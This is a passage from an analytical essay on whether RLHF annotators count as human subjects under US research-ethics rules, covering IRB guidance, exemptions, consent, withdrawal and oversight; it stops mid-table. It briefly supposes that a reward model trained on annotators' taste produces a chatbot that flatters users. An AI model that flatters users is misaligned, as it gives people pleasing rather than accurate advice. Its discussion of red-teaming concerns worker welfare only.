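The distinction between tools and evidence also becomes less clear. A reward model is a tool for training a chatbot, but it is also a statistical summary of people's choices. This resembles the blood pressure study, where measurements of individuals support a claim about a population. Kaushik and colleagues write that research clearly involves human subjects when researchers treat the workers as representative of a larger group. Annotators may be a poor sample of a chatbot's users. That would weaken the claim about users, but the data would still be about the annotators.

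However, some labels that developers call preferences record judgments rather than tastes. An annotator told to choose the answer with fewer factual errors is doing something closer to part-of-speech tagging. UC Santa Cruz similarly distinguishes a general attitude, which is information about the person, from a concrete assessment within the person's expertise, which is not. By this standard, a lawyer who writes a rubric for grading contracts is giving an assessment, while someone who says which of two poems is nicer is expressing an attitude.

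The distinction can be difficult to draw, even in the university's own example. The university classes a political scientist's answer about who is the strongest candidate in a race as a general attitude, though many political scientists would consider this exactly their expertise. An ordinary chatbot comparison is even harder to classify, because an annotator may judge accuracy by the company's instructions and tone by personal taste, then record both judgments in a single click.

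How a project handles disagreement may help show whether its annotators are human subjects. Suppose seven annotators in ten choose answer A. If the researchers regard the other three as mistaken, and perhaps retrain them, they are using the annotators to measure the answers. If they instead conclude that about 70% of people prefer A, they are measuring people. The training method doesn't show which of these the researchers are doing, because it treats careless mistakes and differences of taste alike.

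Quality checks can also turn a study of systems into a study of people. In another of UC Santa Cruz's examples, engineers rate two systems from 1 to 10, and the investigators analyse whether individual engineers rate consistently. The university counts this as human subjects research because its purpose is to learn how reliable the raters are. An AI researcher who publishes a study of annotators' consistency has therefore probably studied the annotators, even if the labels concern only code quality.

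### How ethics boards interpret "about whom"

Whittier College's *Do I Need IRB/HSPC Review?* calls the phrase "about whom" key. It tells researchers to consider whether a project focuses on a person or on policies, practices or procedures the person knows about. Interviews about things such as products or policies may fall outside the definition. The college's examples are interviews with students about cafeteria menus and with managers about travel reimbursement. The University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* similarly excludes a survey of librarians about the rising cost of journals.

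Kaushik and colleagues contrast Whittier's guidance with Loyola University's two questions, which cover publication and interaction but not whether the information is about the participants. Concordia University Chicago's *Institutional Review Board (IRB)* uses the same two questions. Loyola University Chicago's newer *Is IRB review required?* has no publication question and states that a project that includes interactions with living people "probably involves human subjects data". This is reasonable as advice on when to contact the board, which may want to see more projects than it classifies as human subjects research. The older wording is harder to defend because it states that a project with two yes answers is subject to federal regulations.

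Other universities also ask whom the information is about, but they interpret "about" more broadly than Whittier does. According to the University of Washington, asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Its example is a study in which students think aloud while trying out a new computer interface. The researcher is interested in the interface, but the university still considers the data to be about the students. A preference label is a much shorter record of the same kind of reaction.

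Rosalind Franklin University's *IRB Decision Tree #2* is harder to apply to annotators. It excludes projects that focus only on products or methods, and includes those that focus on people's opinions and choices "regarding themselves" or on how the products or methods affect them. An annotator's opinion of a chatbot answer is about a product, but asking whether the answer comforted the annotator would be about its effect on a person.

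Applied to annotators in a university research project, the guidance would probably lead to these results:

| Guidance | Part-of-speech tag | Personal preference between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whittier College | Not a human subject | Probably not a human subject, because the question concerns a product |
| University of Washington | Not a human subject | Usually a human subject, because the question asks what the annotator thinks |
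| UC Santa Cruz | Not a human subject | A human subject if the label expresses a general attitude, but not if it is an expert assessment |
| Loyola University Chicago | Probably a human subject, because the researchers interact with the annotator | Probably a human subject, for the same reason |

Boards therefore disagree more than the contrast between Whittier and Loyola suggests. Those that agree about part-of-speech tags may still disagree about the preferences that RLHF collects.

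SACHRP, the committee that compared AI tools to diagnostic tests, concluded that the rule's wording was never meant to make investigators ask whether identifiable private information is "about" someone, and that the question would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. It considered a researcher who collects pictures of faces from websites to study human faces in general, and asked whether the pictures are about the people in them. The committee compared this to collecting laboratory results from volunteers to establish a normal range, where "about whom" still applies even though the researcher has no interest in any one volunteer's result.

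SACHRP was discussing identifiable private information, which condition (ii) covers. Its conclusion doesn't mean that everything a person tells an investigator is about that person. If researchers never learn who their annotators are, the labels can fall within the definition only through condition (i), and the committee did not say that investigators could ignore the word "about" when applying that condition. Its reading of condition (ii) is also debatable, since "about whom" comes before both conditions and grammatically applies to each.

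The comparison with normal ranges is still useful for thinking about preferences. A blood test result and a record of someone's taste both describe an individual, even when researchers collect them only to learn about people in general. A part-of-speech tag doesn't describe the annotator in this way.

### Worker IDs and the position of Shmueli and colleagues

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli and colleagues conclude that whether crowdworkers are human subjects is sometimes a grey area. They also warn that counting all crowdworkers as human subjects might have a "chilling effect" and put university researchers at a disadvantage to those in industry. Later work often cites the paper for the stronger view that all crowdworkers are human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues write that it suggests this, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on large language models, describes it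 as asserting that crowdworkers should count as human participants.

Shmueli and colleagues argue that more projects involve human subjects than researchers tend to assume. Benton and colleagues wrote in 2017 that annotating text to train a model involves no human subjects, because nobody is studying what the annotators do. Shmueli and colleagues reply that this isn't so clear. Someone who identifies hate speech may reveal a political orientation, and someone who writes questions and answers may reveal interests and a cultural background. Even for part-of-speech tagging, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, gives researchers the time each worker took. Shmueli and colleagues also reject the idea that paying people turns them from subjects into contractors, since researchers commonly pay subjects for their time.

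Shmueli and colleagues' broadest argument is that a Mechanical Turk worker ID is identifiable private information, so a researcher who obtains one needs at least an initial IRB review. Each worker's ID is permanent and linked to an account with their name, email address and bank details, and Mechanical Turk sends it to the researcher with every completed task. Mechanical Turk accounted for 80% of the tasks in their survey, so by this argument alone most of the field would need ethics review. That may be why others remember the paper as covering all annotators.

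A code could identify a worker even though researchers can't normally look up the account behind it. Lease and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that Amazon used the same code elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for it could lead to the worker's product reviews, and from there to the worker's identity. Some researchers had published the codes, and Gao and colleagues used them to label a ranking of their workers in a 2015 paper.

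New York University's board evidently did not consider collecting worker IDs enough to bring a project under its oversight. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* says that the researchers collected the IDs, kept them secure and planned not to release them.

The argument itself is also problematic, because if obtaining an ID needed for payment is enough to make an annotator a human subject, obtaining a laboratory assistant's bank details should make the assistant one too. Kaushik and colleagues call this consequence absurd, and here it follows from condition (ii). It would make more sense to ask whether the research uses the identifying information, though the word "obtains" doesn't clearly allow for that. Shmueli and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by storing substitute codes that nobody can trace back to the original IDs.

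### Two loopholes

Condition (i) covers an investigator who both obtains information about a person through contact and uses it. Kaushik and colleagues identify two ways to separate these activities, so that a project escapes review although the same people do the same tasks. One involves two teams:

1. A team pays crowdworkers to write or label texts and trains a model on the results. It studies the texts and not the workers, so on a narrow reading it has no human subjects.
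2. The team publishes the dataset with anonymous codes in place of the workers' identities.
3. Another team downloads the dataset and uses it to study the workers. This team has never been in contact with them and can't identify them, so it has no human subjects either.

Geva and colleagues followed this pattern. They predicted which worker had written a text, and also tested whether models trained on texts from one group of workers generalised to texts from others. The models did not, which suggests that they had partly learned the habits of particular writers.

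This division of labour removes a check on how the original team treated the workers. Anonymous codes protect people from later exposure, but they can't make up for a misleading description of the task or for hours spent reading abuse. When medical records are reused, the patients at least had some protection when the records were collected, because doctors and nurses had professional duties to them. Crowdworkers who produce data for research may have had no comparable protection at any stage.

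In a less benign example, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then used the conversations to train safer models. The workers may not have been human subjects, since the researchers wanted to learn about the chatbot's failures. But the researchers also created a taxonomy of offensive language for classifying what humans write, and suggested that future studies could use it.

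Kaushik and colleagues point out that someone could use such data to infer which workers were inclined to use, or good at using, particular kinds of offensive language. The inference could also be badly wrong. The researchers had asked workers to be provocative, so an especially vicious message might show only that its writer had understood the task.

The other loophole requires only one team, which splits its work into two protocols. Suppose that researchers want to know whether conservative and liberal annotators judge political answers differently. As a single study, this is clearly research on human subjects. They could instead proceed as follows:

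1. In one protocol, they collect the labels together with the annotators' political views, but propose to analyse only the labels. They tell the board that the study uses no information about the annotators.
2. They remove everything that identifies the annotators from the full dataset.
3. In a separate protocol, they propose to analyse the political views in the stored data. They tell the board that the study involves no contact with anyone and no identifiable information.

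The annotators answer the same questions as in the single study, and the researchers reach the same findings. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the two-team loophole by making condition (i) cover the release of data, but this wouldn't stop a single team that doesn't release its data.

This second route looks harder to use than they suggest, because federal guidance already restricts it. OHRP's *Guidance on Research Involving Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*, written before the 2018 revision of the rule, covers data in which a code replaces a person's identity. As HHS summarises the policy, research that uses only such data does not involve human subjects if nobody collected the data specifically for the current project through contact with living people, and if the investigators cannot readily identify the people behind the codes. Whittier College has a similar rule.

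A separate team like Geva and colleagues would probably meet both requirements. A team that planned both protocols from the start would have trouble meeting the requirement on why the data were collected, because it gathered the annotators' political views to study them. It would also fail the requirement on identity if it kept the original file or a list matching codes to names.

The guidance is less effective when researchers think of the second question only after they have collected the data, as often happens in machine learning. A board would struggle to tell such a team from one that had planned the split. By then the researchers may also have destroyed the link between the codes and the workers, which protects the workers' privacy but prevents anyone from asking them whether they agree to the new study.

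## What the rules would require of different feedback projects

The Common Rule treats some kinds of research on people more strictly than others. Even if annotators are human subjects, a study that asks them harmless questions may need no ethics review, while one that exposes them to distressing text may need a vote of the full review board. A feedback project at an organisation that has to follow the rule can have one of five outcomes.

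### From no review to a full board

If a feedback project is not human subjects research, the rule requires nothing of it. According to Harvard University's *Investigator Manual* (2024), investigators can use a worksheet to decide whether a project meets the definition, and the board will make a formal determination if they want one.

Exempt research involves human subjects, but only in ways the agencies consider low-risk. It doesn't have to meet the rule's approval criteria or its full consent requirements. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires the exempt categories to cover everything the subjects do, so adding a blood test to an exempt survey, for example, would end the exemption.

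Some exemptions require a limited review, in which the IRB checks that the researchers will protect privacy and keep the data confidential. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* explains that one IRB member can do this review.

In an expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members examine the project on behalf of the board. They apply the same approval criteria as the full board and can approve a project or demand changes, but only the full board can reject it. Research qualifies if it involves no more than minimal risk and falls into a category on a list that HHS publishes, which includes surveys and studies of perception and behaviour.

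Other projects go to the full board. More than half of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve. The board normally reviews the project again at least once a year. It can send someone to watch how the researchers obtain consent and can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

Under both expedited and full review, researchers must minimise risks, choose subjects fairly and protect privacy. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. The rule also requires additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Its examples include economically disadvantaged people, which would describe some crowdworkers.

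Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Choosing between two explanations of why the sky is blue easily meets this standard, but reading descriptions of child abuse all afternoon does not, at least for most people. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life sets the standard. If it is the subject's own, researchers could show a content moderator much worse material than they could show a schoolteacher and still call the risk minimal. People with unpleasant jobs would then bear more of the burden of research, which is hard to reconcile with the Belmont Report's principle of justice.

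### The exemptions that matter for feedback

The survey exemption, 46.104(d)(2), covers research in which the only contact with subjects is through educational tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions, 46.104(d)(3), covers harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand to take part. Both require at least one of the following:

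- The researchers record the information in a way that doesn't let anyone readily work out whose it is, either directly or through a linked code.
- Disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The information is identifiable, and an IRB has carried out a limited review.

A study on a sensitive topic can therefore still qualify for the survey exemption. For example, it could ask adults about crimes they had committed, keep their names, and be exempt after a limited review of its privacy measures.

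It is less clear that labelling is a "survey procedure", a term the rule does not define. Making twenty comparisons on a rating scale looks much like filling in a questionnaire, but labelling full-time for three months or writing model answers does not.

An intervention counts as benign only if it is brief, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have significant lasting effects. Researchers must also have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles with background noise, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. If researchers mislead subjects about the study's purpose, the subjects must have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) describes the exemption as meant for research in which IRB review would probably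 add little protection.

The exemption for stored data, 46.104(d)(4), covers new research on identifiable information collected for another purpose. It applies, for instance, if the information is publicly available, or if the researchers record it without identifiers, do not contact the people and do not try to re-identify them. SACHRP thought these two provisions could cover much AI research, and considered the result "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". Someone can now combine several datasets to identify people whom no single dataset identifies. For feedback projects, the exemption matters mostly to later users of a dataset, because the team that first pays annotators is collecting new data.

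The rule also exempts taste tests and studies of whether consumers accept a food. Only human subjects research needs an exemption, so the agencies evidently thought that asking people which of two biscuits they prefer could be human subjects research. This gives some support to treating comparisons of chatbot answers the same way. It isn't decisive, because tasters also eat the biscuits, and the exemption's conditions all concern the safety of the food.

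### Who may declare a study exempt

Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt, because only an IRB can decide that. On their account, a researcher at an institution bound by the Common Rule violates the rule by starting a study without IRB review, even if the study would have been exempt. They cite 46.109(a), which gives IRBs authority over exempt research but mentions only the exemptions that require limited IRB review.

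OHRP interprets the rule differently. In its published answers to common questions, the office states that the regulations don't specify who may decide whether a study is exempt, or require anyone besides the investigator to take part. It recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it describes as acceptable a system in which a researcher completes a yes-or-no checklist, files it with the institution and starts work immediately. The answers use the rule's numbering from before the 2018 revision, but the current section on exemptions doesn't name a decision-maker either.

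Kaushik and colleagues are therefore right about studies that need limited review, but they overstate the federal requirement for the rest. Their advice is still sensible for many university researchers, whose institutions often have stricter policies. At the University of Oregon, for example, researchers can't declare a study exempt. The research compliance office makes that determination, citing OHRP's recommendation, and the compliance officer responsible might not sit on the IRB.

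An outside check is particularly useful for annotation, where the hard questions are whether labels are about the annotator and whether a worker ID identifies anyone. A machine learning researcher who has never dealt with an ethics board might not notice either question. A mistaken exemption is also serious, because no board then reviews a study that needed approval.

### What researchers must tell annotators

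If a project is not exempt, the researchers generally need each annotator's informed consent before they begin. They must first present the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. They must explain that the project is research and describe its purpose, expected duration, procedures, foreseeable risks and expected benefits. They must also say how far they will keep records confidential and whom to contact with questions or about an injury. If they collect identifiable information, they must disclose whether they might remove the identifiers and then reuse or share the data without asking again.

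Katya, the former content marketer who knew her employer's customer only as "the client", would then have learned what her work was for. She might still not have learned the client's name, which is not on the list. But the rule also requires researchers to provide whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, and many people would want to know whose product they were helping to build. The list's only provision on commercial profit concerns biological samples, so researchers need not tell annotators that a company expects to make money from their labels.

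A consent form cannot include language that waives subjects' legal rights or releases anyone from liability for negligence. It must also state that taking part is voluntary and that subjects may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. This requirement is hard to apply to piecework. If an annotator would earn $5 for a set of 50 comparisons but stops after 40, the rule doesn't specify whether withholding the $5 is a penalty. Paying for each comparison, or for time worked, would avoid the problem.

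None of these detailed requirements applies to an exempt survey. For a benign intervention, subjects must agree beforehand, but researchers need not go through the full list. A university can require more than the rule does.

### Six projects

The following cases assume that each project is research and that the organisation has to follow the rule.

Suppose a university team collects comparisons of helpfulness, trains a model on them and never looks at who chose what. The project probably has no human subjects if the annotators are assessing accuracy, but some boards would consider the annotators subjects if they are expressing their own tastes. Even then, the survey exemption would probably apply, because the team can replace worker IDs with untraceable codes and because revealing that someone prefers shorter answers is unlikely to put their job at risk. The team could therefore usually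 proceed without the board's approval, whether or not preferences count as information about the annotator.

Now suppose the team analyses the same labels to find out whether some annotators are stricter, faster or more consistent than others. The annotators are clearly subjects if the team planned this analysis when it collected the labels. The survey exemption may still apply, but its condition that disclosure be harmless becomes harder to meet. If a platform or an employer learned that a worker was careless, that worker's job prospects could suffer. The team would have to remove the link to worker IDs or ask for a limited review. If the team thought of the question only after collecting the labels, the analysis might escape review through one of the loopholes Kaushik and colleagues describe.

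*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a dataset that links people's preferences to their demographics and opinions. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and surveyed them about their background, their use of chatbots and what they wanted from them. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked for some conversations on any topic, some about the participant's values and some about controversial issues. Participants saw answers from several models and rated each from 1 to 100, so the dataset shows both what people said they wanted and what they liked in practice.

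PRISM's participants would be human subjects even on a narrow reading of the Common Rule, because the researchers wanted to learn how preferences differ between people. The background survey fits the survey exemption. The conversations fit it less well, since the researchers controlled which models answered, which looks like an intervention. An exempt project may combine several categories, so a board could exempt the conversations as benign interventions. But it would have to accept that the researchers had no reason to expect participants to be offended, and a live model discussing abortion or immigration could easily write something offensive.

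Privacy is the other difficulty, because a person's country, age, religion and opinions could together identify them, especially if few participants came from that country, and people sometimes mention personal details in conversation. An American board would therefore probably want at least a limited review, and might choose expedited review because of the controversial topics. The actual study went through ethics review at the University of Oxford and participants gave informed consent, so they may have received more protection than an American exemption would have required.

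A reward model fitted to each annotator goes further than an analysis of group differences, because it describes each person's taste and predicts choices that the person never made. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one reward for everyone, but a team can use the same formula with separate rewards for each annotator. If seven annotators choose A and three choose B, the individual version can give A the higher reward for the seven and B the higher reward for the three, instead of fitting a single gap between the answers for all ten. A model fitted to someone's reactions to political answers could in effect estimate their politics.

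When a team models each annotator's rewards from labels it collects itself, the annotators are plainly human subjects. The survey exemption could cover the collection if the team stores the rewards under codes that can't be traced to the annotators, or if the topics are innocuous. If the rewards are linked to worker IDs and reveal political or religious opinions, the project would need a limited review. Building these models from another team's anonymous dataset may need no review.

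To test how to ask a question, researchers randomly assign annotators to different wordings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports three studies of related changes. In one, the researchers changed the preference question. In the others, they trained people to follow a particular model of preference or showed them quantities the model uses that people normally cannot see. They aimed to make people's choices better fit the training algorithm's assumptions without changing what people valued.

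Assigning people to different versions is an intervention, so the survey exemption, which covers only interactions, does not fit well. The exemption for benign interventions fits if the task is short and the annotators are adults who agree beforehand. A company that tested two wordings on its chatbot's users without telling them could not use that exemption. If the rule applied to that company, the test would probably need expedited review, and the reviewers would have to waive the consent requirement.

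Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful text, is the hardest case. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) published 38,961 such attempts by crowdworkers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They report that they put clear warnings in the instructions, encouraged workers to avoid topics they could not tolerate, surveyed them about their wellbeing and, where the platform allowed it, paid for time instead of setting quotas. An ethics board might well have asked for the same measures, because warnings disclose foreseeable risks and paying for time makes it easier to stop. But the company chose the measures itself, and nobody independent had to decide whether they were sufficient.

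If a red-teaming project studies only the model's failures, a narrow reading of "about whom" leaves the workers outside the rule. The project most likely to upset people could then receive no review. If the researchers also study which workers succeed or how the work affects them, the workers are human subjects. An exemption is unlikely because provoking a chatbot is not much like answering a survey, and the researchers expect offensive text, since the task is meant to produce it. Expedited review would be possible if the risk were minimal, but long sessions on violence or abuse would probably need review by the full board.

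| Project | Are the annotators human subjects? | Probable outcome | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons used only as training data | Probably not if they assess quality; possibly if they express taste | No review, or exempt | The team starts studying the annotators |
| The same labels analysed for differences between annotators | Yes, if the team planned the analysis when it collected the labels | Exempt, perhaps after limited review | The team uses stored labels that identify nobody |
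| PRISM, which links preferences to demographics and opinions | Yes | Exempt after limited review, or expedited review | The board expects the conversations to cause offence |
| A reward model fitted to each annotator | Yes, if the team collects the labels | Exempt, perhaps after limited review | The rewards reveal sensitive opinions and are linked to worker IDs |
| A randomised test of how to ask the question | Yes | Exempt | The annotators don't agree beforehand, or are children |
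| Red-teaming | Perhaps not if the team studies only the model; yes if it studies the workers | No review, or expedited review | The material poses more than minimal risk, which means full board review |

HHS is considering a revision that may make more projects exempt and could allow more flexibility in reviewing very small changes to approved plans. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of American public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposal stage. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the plan, reports that HHS also wants to redefine "undue influence" and had not published the proposed text by 20 September 2026. A narrower definition could affect annotators who need the money, because a board may currently ask whether financial need makes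 it hard for them to refuse.

### Effects that boards do not weigh

Even a full board would not consider some of the most important consequences of feedback work. Under 46.111(a)(2), an IRB weighs the risks of taking part against the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The rule's example is the effect of research on public policy.

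Suppose annotators tend to prefer flattering answers, and a model trained on their choices flatters its users. A board could ask whether the labelling is distressing or whether the records are secure, but it would not normally reject the study on the grounds that millions of users might later receive bad advice. The same applies if translators label data for a system that will replace translators. The study's own subjects would suffer the harm, but it would come from the use of the results, not from the labelling.

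There is a reasonable case for this limit. An IRB, which needs only five members, has little ability to predict how a technology will affect society. It can judge more confidently what will happen to a few hundred subjects. If it were allowed to weigh social effects, it might also block research on drugs, policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies that the findings could support.

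SACHRP pointed out, however, that the rule lets boards count benefits to society in general but not the corresponding harms. The committee thought that the most important harms from AI research fall on groups, for example when a system profiles people or reinforces existing bias. It expected most IRBs to read the rule as preventing them from protecting against such harms. It suggested that many foreseeable harms extend beyond any single institution and that the federal government could address them better.

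The exclusion covers only "long-range" effects of "applying" the knowledge gained. If researchers release an experimental chatbot to users as part of a study, its effects on those users happen during the research, and a board can consider them. The rule also requires researchers to tell subjects about reasonably foreseeable risks to them, and lets a board require further information that would help protect their rights and welfare. A board could therefore plausibly require a team to tell translators that the model may compete with them for work, even if it could not reject the study for that reason. The translators could then decide whether to take part, although refusing would do little to stop the model if others were willing to label.

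### Withdrawing after a model has learned from the labels

Subjects have a right to stop participating at any time, but that doesn't clearly include a right to have their earlier answers deleted. OHRP's guidance on withdrawal allows researchers to keep and analyse data collected before the person left, as long as the approved plan covers the analysis. The person's answers to a survey therefore usually remain in the averages, while answers given in feedback work may also continue to influence a product trained on them.

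Withdrawal is simplest before training, when the team only has to find the annotator's labels and delete them. To do so, it must still be able to tell whose labels are whose. Untraceable codes make an exemption easier to obtain, but they make it impossible to honour a later request to withdraw. A team could keep the list linking codes to people until a stated withdrawal deadline, then destroy it.

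Once the team has trained a reward model, deleting a label from the file doesn't change the model. The label's influence depends on how many others there were. If seven of ten annotators preferred answer A, the gap between the two rewards that best fits their labels is about 0.847. If one of the seven withdraws and the team retrains the model, six of nine prefer A and the gap falls to 0.693. If 700 of 1,000 annotators preferred A and one of the 700 withdraws, retraining lowers the gap by only about 0.001. Developers rarely collect a thousand labels for the same pair, so one person can matter more on an unusual prompt, but most people in a large pooled dataset have very little effect on the model.

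That may reassure someone who worries about privacy, but it is less reassuring to an annotator who withdraws because they object to the product, since their labour has still contributed to it. To remove that contribution fully, the company would have to retrain the reward model without their labels, then retrain the chatbot that was trained with it and any later models trained on that chatbot's answers. Methods for making a model forget particular data can take less computation, but the result generally only approximates a model trained without the data. Nobody can recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

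A reward model fitted to each annotator is partly an exception, because the company can delete the rewards for a person who leaves and stop predicting that person's choices. But that person's labels may still have shaped the parts of the model that all annotators share.

The rule partly addresses this by requiring researchers, where appropriate, to explain the consequences of withdrawing and how a subject can end participation in an orderly way. In a feedback project, researchers could honestly tell annotators that they can stop whenever they like and can have their labels deleted up to a certain date, but that models trained before then will keep whatever they learned.

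## Which organisations must seek review, and how often researchers do

These requirements depend on who conducts and funds the research. A university researcher may need a review board's approval to collect labels that a company could collect without any approval.

### Who has to follow the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. An AI company that pays for its own research normally doesn't have to follow it, however many people take part. If the company accepts a federal grant for a study of human subjects, it has to follow the rule in that study but not in its other work.

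Shmueli et al. and McKee both report that virtually all American universities go further than the rule requires and apply it to research on people regardless of who funds the work. A student who buys 500 labels with a private gift may therefore have to contact the ethics board, even though a company that buys five million does not.

Some universities have also promised the government that they will do this. An institution that wants federal money for research on human subjects files a Federalwide Assurance, promising to follow the rule. The form has included a box that American institutions could tick to extend the promise to all their nonexempt research, whatever its funding. OHRP announced in its *July Newsletter* (2025) that it planned to remove the box as part of shortening the form. Without the box, a university could still require review of everything under its own policy, but a researcher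 who ignored that policy in a privately funded study would break only the university's rules.

The FDA has its own rules on human subjects, which apply to clinical studies of the products it regulates, even those run by private companies without public money. A company testing a chatbot as a medical device could therefore need an IRB's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federally funded study of such a product may have to meet both the FDA's rules and those for federally funded research. The FDA proposed bringing the two sets of rules closer together in 2022 but had not finalised the change by April 2026.

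McKee thinks companies should not escape scrutiny by describing their research as product improvement. Many state broader goals, such as creating safe AI that benefits humanity, which McKee takes as evidence that their research aims at generalizable knowledge. But a mission statement is weak evidence of what a particular labelling project is designed to find out. Even if McKee is right, the Common Rule would not bind these companies, because funding is a separate condition.

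### When a university and a company work together

Suppose a university and an AI company want to learn what kinds of people prefer flattering chatbot answers. They need 2,000 annotators to compare answers and fill in a personality questionnaire. The annotators are clearly human subjects, but whether anyone has to review the study depends on how the partners divide the work and the money.

OHRP's test is whether an institution is "engaged" in the research. Under its 2008 guidance, an institution is generally engaged if its staff interact with subjects for the study, obtain identifiable private information about them or obtain their consent. An institution that receives a federal grant for the study is also engaged, even if others do all the work with subjects.

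If the university's researchers recruit and question the annotators, the university is engaged in the research. Its policy will normally require a review or an exemption, even without a federal grant. The company can supply the chatbot and receive anonymous results without being engaged in it.

The outcome changes if the company recruits the annotators at its own expense and gives the university only anonymous answers. The rule doesn't bind the company, and the university isn't engaged in the research because its staff don't contact the annotators or learn who they are. Federal rules then don't require anyone to review the study, even if the academics wrote every question. This is close to what happened with Facebook and Cornell.

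A federal grant to the university closes this gap, because holding the grant makes the university engaged even though the company still does the recruiting. If the company collects the data as a research partner, it is normally engaged too and has to file its own assurance. A labelling firm that the partners hire may not be engaged, because the guidance excludes firms that provide a routine commercial service, as long as their work doesn't merit authorship and they don't administer the intervention being tested.

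These boundaries are unclear even in medicine. Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, interviewed Molly Klote, who had just lost her job as OHRP's director. Klote described "a lot of consternation" about what counts as engagement in multi-site clinical trials. OHRP has not updated the 2008 guidance, which predates the use of RLHF to train chatbots.

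### State laws and other countries

Maryland goes further than the federal government. Its Health-General code requires all human subjects research to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it, so a company that studied annotators in Maryland could need an IRB's approval. But because the state uses the federal standards, the company could still argue that it was only improving a product or that the labels were not about the annotators. It is also unclear whether the law applies when a company elsewhere hires a crowdworker who lives in Maryland.

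After the emotional contagion experiment, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken this law by experimenting on their users, and asked Maryland's attorney general to act. Apparently no court has tested their argument, nor has the state used the law against an AI developer. California and New York also have laws on human research, but neither fits ordinary labelling, because California's concerns medical experiments and New York's concerns interventions on a subject's body.

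Canada's three federal research funding agencies issue the country's main research ethics policy, TCPS 2. Institutions that take the agencies' money must apply the policy to all research under their auspices, including privately funded projects. American universities mostly extend their own review rules this far by choice. TCPS 2 treats people as participants if their data, or their responses to a researcher's questions, are relevant to the research question. A study of who likes flattery clearly meets this test. But the policy does not cover a private company that receives no agency funding.

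The United Kingdom has no general law that requires ethics review of research on people. Specific laws require it in areas such as drug trials and research on adults who lack the capacity to consent. For most other studies, the requirement comes from universities and funders. Oxford reviewed PRISM, the dataset that links preferences to demographics, under this system. A British company collecting the same data on its own would have had no general duty to seek review.

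China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect in December 2023, apply directly to companies as well as universities and hospitals. They cover research with human participants, including tests and surveys. Organisations that work on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Some projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. Reviewers in China can therefore consider social effects that an American IRB must leave aside. Routine labelling for a commercial chatbot may fall outside the measures, since a company could describe it as production rather than research.

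### Federal oversight since 2025

The American bodies that might have clarified the position of annotators have lost much of their capacity. HHS terminated SACHRP, the committee that had compared AI tools to diagnostic tests, on 31 March 2025. Klote, who had been director for only six months, was dismissed with effect from 18 July as part of wider cuts to the federal workforce. Klote considered the dismissal a mistake and had spent months trying to reverse it.

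Several unfinished projects would have been relevant to AI research. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Klote had developed an online tool that uses a series of questions to indicate whether a project is research and what approval it needs. OHRP was adapting it for HHS-funded studies, but the work stopped because nobody was left to do it. The tool could have given researchers more consistent answers than the conflicting university guidance on annotators, if its designers had first decided what "about whom" means.

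Klote also doubted that limited IRB review, the privacy check that some exempt studies need, was achieving its purpose. She had no data to show this and wanted to collect some before changing the rule. A plan to audit NIH-funded research without waiting for complaints ended when the official who had agreed to pay for it retired. Without such audits, a researcher who wrongly declares a study exempt may never be questioned about it.

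Klote told Defino that she wanted to deregulate and streamline, and her plans included new exemptions, so OHRP would not necessarily have brought more annotation under review if she had stayed. Her departure mainly deprives AI researchers of clear answers.

### How many papers report ethics review

Shmueli and colleagues searched the papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 14 (2%) mentioned IRB review or an exemption, including none from 2015 or 2016 and five of the 180 from 2020. More of them, 17%, mentioned payment, though some gave only the total cost of a dataset.

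Many of these researchers probably never considered asking a review board. Shmueli and colleagues quote 2020 teaching material from Carnegie Mellon University that told students "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" because it isn't an experiment with human subjects. That is reasonable for part-of-speech tagging, but not for every task that crowdworkers do.

McKee covered a wider range of AI research by having a language model read 9,556 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. The software split each paper into passages of 1,000 characters. For each passage, the model answered questions about whether the researchers had collected new data from people, reused existing data or merely discussed a topic involving people. It then combined these answers into a judgment of the whole paper. It found 838 papers, or 8.8%, with new human data, and checked what they reported:

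| What the papers reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
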